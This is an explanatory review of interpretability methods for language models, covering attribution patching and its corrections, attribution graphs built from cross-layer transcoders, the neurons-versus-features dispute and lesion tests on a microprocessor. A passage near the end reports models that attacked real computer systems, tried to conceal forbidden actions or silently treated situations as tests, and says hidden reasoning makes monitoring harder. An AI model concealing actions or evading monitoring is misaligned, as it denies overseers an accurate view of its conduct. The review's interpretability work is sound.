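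Let m(a) be the output measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of one unit's activation a. Patching changes the activation to a + δ. If m is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives

m(a + δ) − m(a) = ∇m · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where ∇m is the gradient at a and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

estimated effect = ∇m · δ

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give δ for every unit, and one backward pass gives every gradient. The estimate has the same form as gradient times input, with the other prompt as the baseline, and the same weakness. The table shows the results for the original example network when the original input is (1, 1) and the replacement values come from (0, 0).

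| What is patched | Change | Slope of y at (1, 1) | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | −1 each | 0 each | 0 | −1 |
| h1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| h2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| h3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The estimates for the hidden units are exact because y is a weighted sum of them. The estimate for the input is wrong because y is saturated at (1, 1).

### Scoring connections

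Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to the connections, or edges, between components. In a transformer, the input to a component v is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Changing the output of a component u along the edge to v alone therefore changes v's input by the same amount, and the estimated effect on the loss L is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss L with respect to v's input. The loss is usually the output measure with its sign reversed. The edges whose scores are largest in absolute value form the circuit.

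Saturation can likewise give an edge a score near zero even when patching it would matter. Hanna and colleagues borrowed the remedy from integrated gradients. They blend the token vectors of the two prompts in m equal steps and average the gradient over the blends:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′))

where s and s′ are the token vectors of the original and corrupted prompts. Five steps were enough in their experiments. In the example network, five steps between (0, 0) and (1, 1) give an average gradient of 0.4 for each input and an estimated effect of −0.8, much closer to the true −1 than the single gradient's 0.

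Blending also allows a different measure of damage, the divergence between the patched and unpatched models' predictions. Ordinary edge attribution patching can't use this measure because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the original prompt, so its gradient there is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They built circuits of up to 2,000 edges, replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt, and measured the share of performance that survived. The differences depended heavily on the task:

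- On the indirect-object task, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8.
- On naming the country of a capital city, the integrated version was at least 0.2 more faithful than the plain one at every circuit size.
- On making a verb agree with its subject, the plain method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. Many of the heads it chose had no incoming edges, so they received no information from the prompt and the researchers had to remove them. It also underrated the edge from the input to the first MLP, which this task cannot do without.

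The evidence is mixed on whether the integrated version succeeds by estimating each intervention more accurately. On every task, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching, higher than the plain method's. But its total error was not consistently lower, and the plain method's ranking of all edges was closer to the exact one. The integrated version did better mainly among the 50 or so most important edges, and errors in the rest matter little because most edges are almost irrelevant.

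These experiments also show that judging a circuit by how many components it shares with another can be misleading. The circuits for capital cities and for naming a word's category (a diamond is a gem) had a node overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capital cities, but the capital-city circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on categories.

Edge scores can also cancel when they are summed over token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that most automatic methods sum scores this way, so an edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another looks useless. They ranked GPT-2 small's edges on the indirect-object task twice, once by summing signed scores over positions and once by summing absolute values. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings,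 compared with 3.9% between rankings made from different samples of the data. Scoring each position separately avoids the problem. On a task about ordering years, it gave similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

### Relevance patching

Another way to improve the estimate is to keep a single backward pass but replace the gradient with a different backward rule. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use layer-wise relevance propagation for this:

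estimated effect = δ · ρ

The coefficient ρ replaces the gradient. A program computes it by treating certain factors as constants during the backward pass. Many transformers use an activation function of the form z × Φ(z), where Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The rule holds Φ(z) fixed, as the pullback does. Layer normalisation divides each state by a measure of its spread, and the rule holds that divisor fixed. Where the model multiplies two signals, the rule halves the credit to avoid counting it twice. Linear layers keep their ordinary gradient.

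Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. The table gives the correlations for four of the models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second in each cell.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
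| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The improvement was largest for MLPs in the GPT-2 models. Nanda had already found the plain estimate unreliable in GPT-2 small's first MLP and in the residual stream. Activations in the residual stream are large, and layer normalisation makes the effect of changing them far from linear.

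The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, are much weaker, with a correlation of 0.55 to 0.62 that leaves most of the variation between components unexplained. Correlation is also unaffected by errors of scale, so even a perfect correlation would not mean that the estimated effects had the right size. The case for relevance patching is empirical, because there is no general proof that holding these factors constant brings the result closer to an intervention.

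A second experiment used the estimates to select features for subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. The circuits were about as faithful as those that integrated gradients found with ten steps, and finding them took much less computation. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while around 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

Relevance patching does not improve the estimate in the example network, because its rules give the ordinary gradient for ReLU units. The estimated effect of moving the input from (1, 1) to (0, 0) is still 0.

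### Comparing methods on a benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark to compare such methods on the same tasks and models. Each method ranks the edges of a model, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It replaces everything outside each circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt and computes the faithfulness f, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. One of the two main scores is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1:

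circuit-model distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Cₖ is the circuit with a fraction k of the edges. A lower distance is better. The table shows some of the first results, from April 2025. The multiple-choice questions are about the colours of objects, and the science questions come from a school-level test.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science, Llama-3.1 8B |
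|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Hanna and colleagues' method, which blends the inputs, did best overall, but plain edge attribution patching beat it on two of these five columns. The differences between gradient methods are small on GPT-2 small and grow on other models and tasks, which is a reason not to rely on GPT-2 small alone when choosing a method.

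Exact patching did worse than its approximations on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. They also note that it scores each edge separately, and the effect of removing many edges together can be quite different from the sum of their separate effects. Even an estimate that matched exact patching perfectly would have this second problem.

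The distance weights every proportion of edges from 0 to 1 equally, so circuits with no more than 2% of the edges make up at most about 2% of the range. Researchers who want to understand a circuit usually look for one that small, as Hanna and colleagues did, so a low distance is only indirect evidence that a method can find such a circuit.

All these circuits also depend on the choice of counterfactual prompt, since patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this dependence by ranking components without corrupted prompts. It computes gradients with respect to the model's weights on many paraphrases of each prompt, finds the directions that these gradients share, and ranks heads and MLP weights by how much they contribute to those directions. In GPT-2 small, its ten highest-ranked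 heads for the indirect-object task all belonged to the known circuit. But the ranking doesn't estimate the effect of any particular intervention, and the paper still evaluates it by patching in corrupted activations.

### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that the largest term attribution patching leaves out is usually the quadratic one, ½ δᵀHδ, and that it arises mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the patched value. Earlier corrections had focused on local curvature, the curvature of the patched component itself. Across three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A correction based on local curvature gave errors of more than 750%, far worse than no correction.

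H is too large to compute in full, but the product Hδ takes only one extra backward pass. A program computes the gradient ∇m, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result. The corrected estimate is

∇m · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

When δ is large, this estimate can overshoot. The multi-step version divides δ into K equal parts, recomputes both terms at the start of each, and adds up the results. If the second derivatives change smoothly along the way, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

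Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In "factual" tasks, the model must recall a fact after a random token has replaced one token of the prompt.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
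| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |

The five-step correction works very well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Llama. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, an overshoot that the theory allows for. On the two factual tasks in the table, every method left an error of 40% or more, which is hard to explain by the quadratic term alone. Integrated gradients along the path from a to a + δ must approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, so either the output changes very abruptly somewhere on that path or the error has another source.

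Cost is the main argument for the correction in larger models. For models with 8 billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients for every head would take about 25 GPU-days per task, while the one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. They save more time by correcting only the estimates that look unreliable, using the score

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |∇m · δ|)

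A value near 1 means that the omitted term is as large as the estimate. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, correcting only the components with R of at least 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. The score works less well as a general test for bad estimates. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

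Head 4.11, part of the indirect-object circuit, was the seventh most important head in GPT-2 by exact patching, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Its R of 1.32 clearly flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang describe it as a duplicate-token head, whereas Wang and colleagues had classed it as a previous-token head.

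The theory requires the output to be twice differentiable, which holds for the smooth activation functions in most language models but not for ReLU. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so H is zero within each piece and undefined where the pieces meet. The one-step corrected estimate for moving the example network's input from (1, 1) to (0, 0) is therefore 0 + 0 = 0, although the true effect is −1. Zhang and Wang's procedure flags any estimate of exactly zero, so it would flag this one but not correct it.

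Dividing the move into steps makes the estimate more accurate. With five steps it is −0.8, the same as for integrated gradients, because the second-derivative terms are all zero, leaving only the gradients. With 25 steps it is −0.96. For an odd number of steps K, the error here is 1/K, which shrinks much more slowly than the 1/K² error for smooth networks.

Zhang and Wang left relevance patching out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail, so nobody has shown which of the two corrections is more accurate on the same components.

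### Estimates in robot-control models

Most of this evidence comes from language models, and attribution patching may not carry over to other kinds of transformer. Wulff and Cangelosi (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026) tested it in two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions in five ways, such as replacing a word with a synonym, changing "left" to "right", or deleting the text. They used attribution patching on 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations to estimate each layer's effect on the error in the predicted movements, and then patched some of the layers exactly.

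In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is not significantly different from zero, and the rank correlation was 0.097.

When the instruction gave the opposite direction, attribution patching in π0.5 predicted effects close to zero or slightly positive in layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, while exact patching found strongly negative ones. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation to 0.251 but left the ordinary correlation at 0.097, so these cases were not the only problem. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear interactions build up over the many layers between the patch and the output. This fits Zhang and Wang's account, but nobody has tested whether second derivatives would correct the estimates in π0.5.

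Several of the final layers in both models had negative estimated effects. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that this may be self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the altered instruction as they do in language models. They did not test this by ablating layers, and in π0.5 the negative estimates may be wrong.

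## Tracing a language model's answer back through features and neurons

Attribution patching makes errors because the network is nonlinear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead trace the answer backward through a simplified copy of the language model, built separately for each prompt, in which the direct effect of one unit on another is exactly linear. The result is an attribution graph, which contains the units that were active on the prompt and the strength of the connections between them. The trace is exact for the copy, but the original model may compute the answer differently, so Ameisen and colleagues check the graph by intervening on the original.

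### Features instead of neurons

The units in these graphs are features rather than neurons because many neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. If that is right, a trace through neurons would pass through many units with no clear meaning.

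A sparse autoencoder's features describe what a layer's activations contain, but not how one layer's features produce the next layer's, because the MLP's neurons lie between them. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its features replace the neurons, which removes the nonlinear step between one layer's features and the next layer's.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

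a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) × x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) × a(1) + D(2→l) × a(2) + … + D(l→l) × a(l)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) is the list of feature activations, and ŷ(l) is the predicted output of the layer's MLP. JumpReLU returns a score unchanged if it is above a learned threshold, and returns zero otherwise. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

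The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features per token were active in the research model and 235 in Haiku. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

Letting a feature contribute to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another, which the shorter graph left out. If the original model has this interaction too, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

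### The replacement model

Substituting the features for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the test left out the easiest cases. Even so, a replacement that predicts a different token half the time can't be used to explain the original's answers reliably.

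They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds the transcoder's errors on that prompt back in as constants, and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. Every activation and output then matches the original exactly.

Holding these values fixed also makes the connections linear. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from different tokens. Both the weights and the vectors normally depend on the input, but with the weights fixed, the output is a linear function of the vectors. Normalisation with a fixed divisor is multiplication by a constant. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold.

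### The weight of an edge

Let aₛ be the activation of a source feature s, and let zₜ be the score of a target feature t before its threshold. The edge from s to t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × wₛₜ, where wₛₜ = Σₗ dₛ(l)ᵀ × J(l→t) × eₜ

The vector dₛ(l) is what s adds to the MLP output at layer l, and eₜ is the vector that t uses to compute its score. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. The matrix J(l→t) carries a change from the source's token and layer to the target's, through every combination of attention heads and residual connections, with the fixed parts held constant. Each target's score is the sum of its incoming edges:

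zₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ

Since wₛₜ is the slope of zₜ with respect to aₛ, the edge weight is gradient times activation. Backtracking gives the same number. If the credit at t equals its score, basic layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to s

(aₛwₛₜ / Σₖ aₖwₖₜ) × zₜ = aₛwₛₜ

The weight is also the direct effect of ablating the source, because setting aₛ to 0 while holding the other sources fixed lowers zₜ by exactly aₛwₛₜ. In the linearised model, the three families of methods therefore give the same value for any single connection.

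They can differ for a chain of connections, as the example network shows if we treat its hidden units as features. At (1, 1), the edges into y are 1 from h1, 1 from h2 and −1 from h3. The edges into h3 are 1 from each input and −1 from its bias. The graph keeps h3 and its negative sign, which CNN Fixations and guided backpropagation dropped. But the paths from each input to y still cancel, as they do in the input gradient, so the graph wrongly predicts that masking both inputs would leave y unchanged.

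### From the output to the prompt

A program builds the graph backward:

1. Start with the logits of the most likely next tokens. One backward pass from each gives the edges from every active feature and every input token.
2. Choose the features with the most influence on those logits, and run a backward pass from each one's score to find its own inputs.
3. Repeat until the important features have been covered and the paths reach the input tokens.
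4. Prune the nodes and edges that matter least.

Some paths traced back from the output end at error nodes instead of reaching the prompt. An error node stands for the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't explain its value. On a prompt about interviewing patent examiners by telephone, 61% of the influence on the output led back to input tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% with separate transcoders.

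Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The program takes the absolute value of every edge weight and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges.

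Because B uses absolute values, opposing paths do not cancel. In the example network at (1, 1), if we ignore the bias, each hidden unit has an influence of 1/3 on y and each input has 1/2. The influence score therefore measures how much a node matters but not the direction of its effect, which has to come from the signed edges.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with 95. To interpret the features, they plotted each one's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then manually grouped features with similar roles.

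At the input, some features represent a number's last digit and others its approximate size. The graph then divides into parallel paths. On one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths compute the approximate size of the sum, through features such as those for values near 92. The paths meet at features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit of the right answer.

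The intermediate step of recognising a combination of digits is unavoidable. A feature's score f is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

When each number contributes separately to a feature's input, the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two are both above the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers without also responding to a wrong sum.

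To check the graph, the researchers set groups of features in the original model to the negative of their usual activations.

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| Last digit of 36 | Last-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact, answer 98 |
| Last digit of 59 | Answer 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | Size path suppressed, last-digit path intact |
| Combination of 6 and 9 | Answers spread over a range of about 5 |
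| Sum ending in 95 | Answers spread over a wider range |

These results support the claim that the paths are largely separate. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact digits. Adding 9 to itself would explain the answer of 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But reversing the other last digit should then give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91.

They also mislabelled some of these features when working from ordinary text. They thought the feature for the combination of 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5, because of what tended to follow it. The error was easy to find because they could list every possible input for the arithmetic, which researchers can do in few other subjects.

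### How well the graphs predict interventions

The checks on a single example are fairly lenient. The researchers changed whole groups of features, often by more than it takes to switch them off, and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct edges almost certain to pass. The effects further along the path are the informative part of such a test.

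As a broader check, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the change in the features downstream. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graph finds the strong connections, but both quantities were unsigned, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graph gets the signs of those connections right.

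A stricter test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement fell considerably over subsequent layers. The replacement model's exact match with the original on the unperturbed prompt therefore does not guarantee that it will respond to changes in the same way, particularly many layers later.

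Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. These connections correspond to what Lehky and Sejnowski called a unit's projective field, as distinct from its receptive field.

Other researchers can now run these tests with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open library that builds attribution graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters and performs the interventions. It needs only one prompt, and people who do not program can use it through the website Neuronpedia. It does not train transcoders, which is the step that takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 processor.

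### What frozen attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which the graphs were "essentially useless", because the important step was determining where to attend. One was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Induction heads attend to "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it shows only that information moved from "Sally" to the output. Path patching can recover the missing step by targeting a head's query, as it did for the name movers in GPT-2 small.

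The same thing happened when Haiku had to choose from three options for the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following "(B)", but did not show how the model had selected 1945. With further work, the researchers found three features that were active on correct options and confirmed through interventions that they were important, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

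Attention is harder to trace because it depends on two tokens at once. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query from one token and a key from another. If each token's state is a sum of features, the score becomes

score = Σₛ Σᵤ aₛaᵤ × (Qdₛ · Kdᵤ)

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices, s runs over the features at one token, and u runs over those at the other. With a hundred active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs to explain for one head, and several heads may share the work.

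Later work has tried to fill this gap with sparse autoencoders for attention or the residual stream, as Hanna and colleagues note in their description of the library.

Another gap is that the graph normally includes only active features. In the one-unit version of the example network, k is off at (1, 1), so it would not appear in the graph. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features switch off when the question is about a known person. Explaining why the model answers such a question therefore requires explaining why those features are off. Researchers can look for these features by comparing a prompt that contains a famous name with one that contains an invented name.

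Error nodes sometimes hide nearly all of the computation behind an answer. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

Features may also be too specific. Haiku completed 12 prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand makes such graphs readable, but adds the researcher's judgement to the result. A wider concern about learned features is that autoencoders trained on random networks can also find features that look meaningful. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering with them.

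### Returning to neurons

If neurons had clear meanings after all, researchers could trace the original model without a transcoder or error nodes. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

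The first experiment tested how many neurons matter at once. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

Tigges and colleagues traced which upstream neurons drive an individual neuron's activation and which downstream neurons use its output. They then grouped the texts that activate the neuron by the circuits involved and called each group a mode. Two texts that look unrelated may belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron that responds to Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

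AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each in ordinary language. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Detection: a second model, given only the description, predicted whether the neuron would activate on a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: the second model predicted the activation token by token. In the high-activation range, using these predictions in place of the ablated neuron undid 73% of the damage that could be restored.
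- Synthesis: a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison because even a vague description would often exclude it. The simulation test is harder to pass and gives more evidence about causes, since it measures whether the description captures the part of the activation that the rest of the model uses. The test still leaves out the neuron's weaker activations.

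### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata makes a broader claim in his informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). From preliminary audits of another model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since neurons in these models can be strongly positive or strongly negative. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

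Cammarata also argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In the image classifier InceptionV1, he and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car from this combination, though the two had supposed that later neurons would. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to generalisation, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect related things. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

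*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several concepts, from superposition, where a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations f + g and f − g, where f and g are unrelated concepts. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the layer has as many neurons as concepts and adding or subtracting the activations recovers each concept exactly. A neuron with two meanings is therefore not in itself evidence for superposition, and evidence against superposition would not establish that neurons are the right units.

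According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes. Both commented before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Hilton's objection still has some force, because describing each neuron does not explain how thousands of them together produce an answer.

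inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, answers the paper with measurements of its own. The 92.2% figure leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that is always on and that Tigges and colleagues had left intact. Counting those neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

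Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In models without experts, larger versions needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
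| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number of neurons grew 36-fold. This is consistent with the finding that individual neurons have clear functions, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. But it means a complete trace through neurons would be enormous, so researchers would still have to prune it or group its units. inneratom-ai also credits November 2025 work by the research organisation Transluce, which found that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful.

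A transcoder needs far fewer active units, about 235 per token in Haiku, but is much less accurate. Its replacement model for the 18-layer network often predicts a different word than the network does, whereas the neuron counts above correspond to a small rise in loss. The models and tests differ, so these figures give only a rough idea of the trade-off. When Ameisen and colleagues compared both kinds of unit on one model, transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons whose weak activations were set to zero, including on automated measures of interpretability. They still expected graphs made of neurons to be useful. Nobody has yet compared neuron descriptions like those of Tigges and colleagues with transcoder features on the same model and with the same interventions.

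### A change of priorities

Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs at Anthropic, whose interpretability team has since moved away from complete decomposition as its main goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In the year before the update, the team turned to research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

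One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so inspecting activations matters more. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. Both reasons are about urgency, not about whether full decomposition would eventually work. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

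Newer tools are often designed to show what a model represents at a given point in its computation, without tracing every step that led there. The Jacobian lens, for example, uses averaged gradients to identify concepts in a model's intermediate layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) describes an improved version that replaces the ordinary backward pass with layer-wise relevance propagation, so backtracking rules are still in use.

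Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) move further from circuit analysis in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

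## Tests on systems whose mechanism is known

Researchers usually apply attribution methods to models that nobody fully understands, so they have no correct answer to check an explanation against. Some have therefore tested the methods on simpler systems: a computer chip that engineers understand completely, networks small enough that a program can list all their circuits, and networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

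### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, an early Atari games console. Engineers know how its transistors form logic gates, how the gates form adders and registers, and how these carry out a program. A simulation reproduces the state of every transistor, so an experimenter can change any part and rerun the simulation, as with an artificial network.

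Jonas and Kording removed each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Result of removing one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| No game started | 1,560 |
| One or two games failed | 385 |

Some of the 385 transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game. Suppose that, during startup, only Donkey Kong adds two numbers that produce a carry at a certain digit. A transistor that handles this carry would be necessary for Donkey Kong alone, but it would do the same job in any program that needed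 the carry. Testing a fourth game might show that the transistor matters there too.

The 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may also have a function, since the test covered only the start of each game.

Recording transistor activity was equally misleading. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, but none of the examples Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting brightness.

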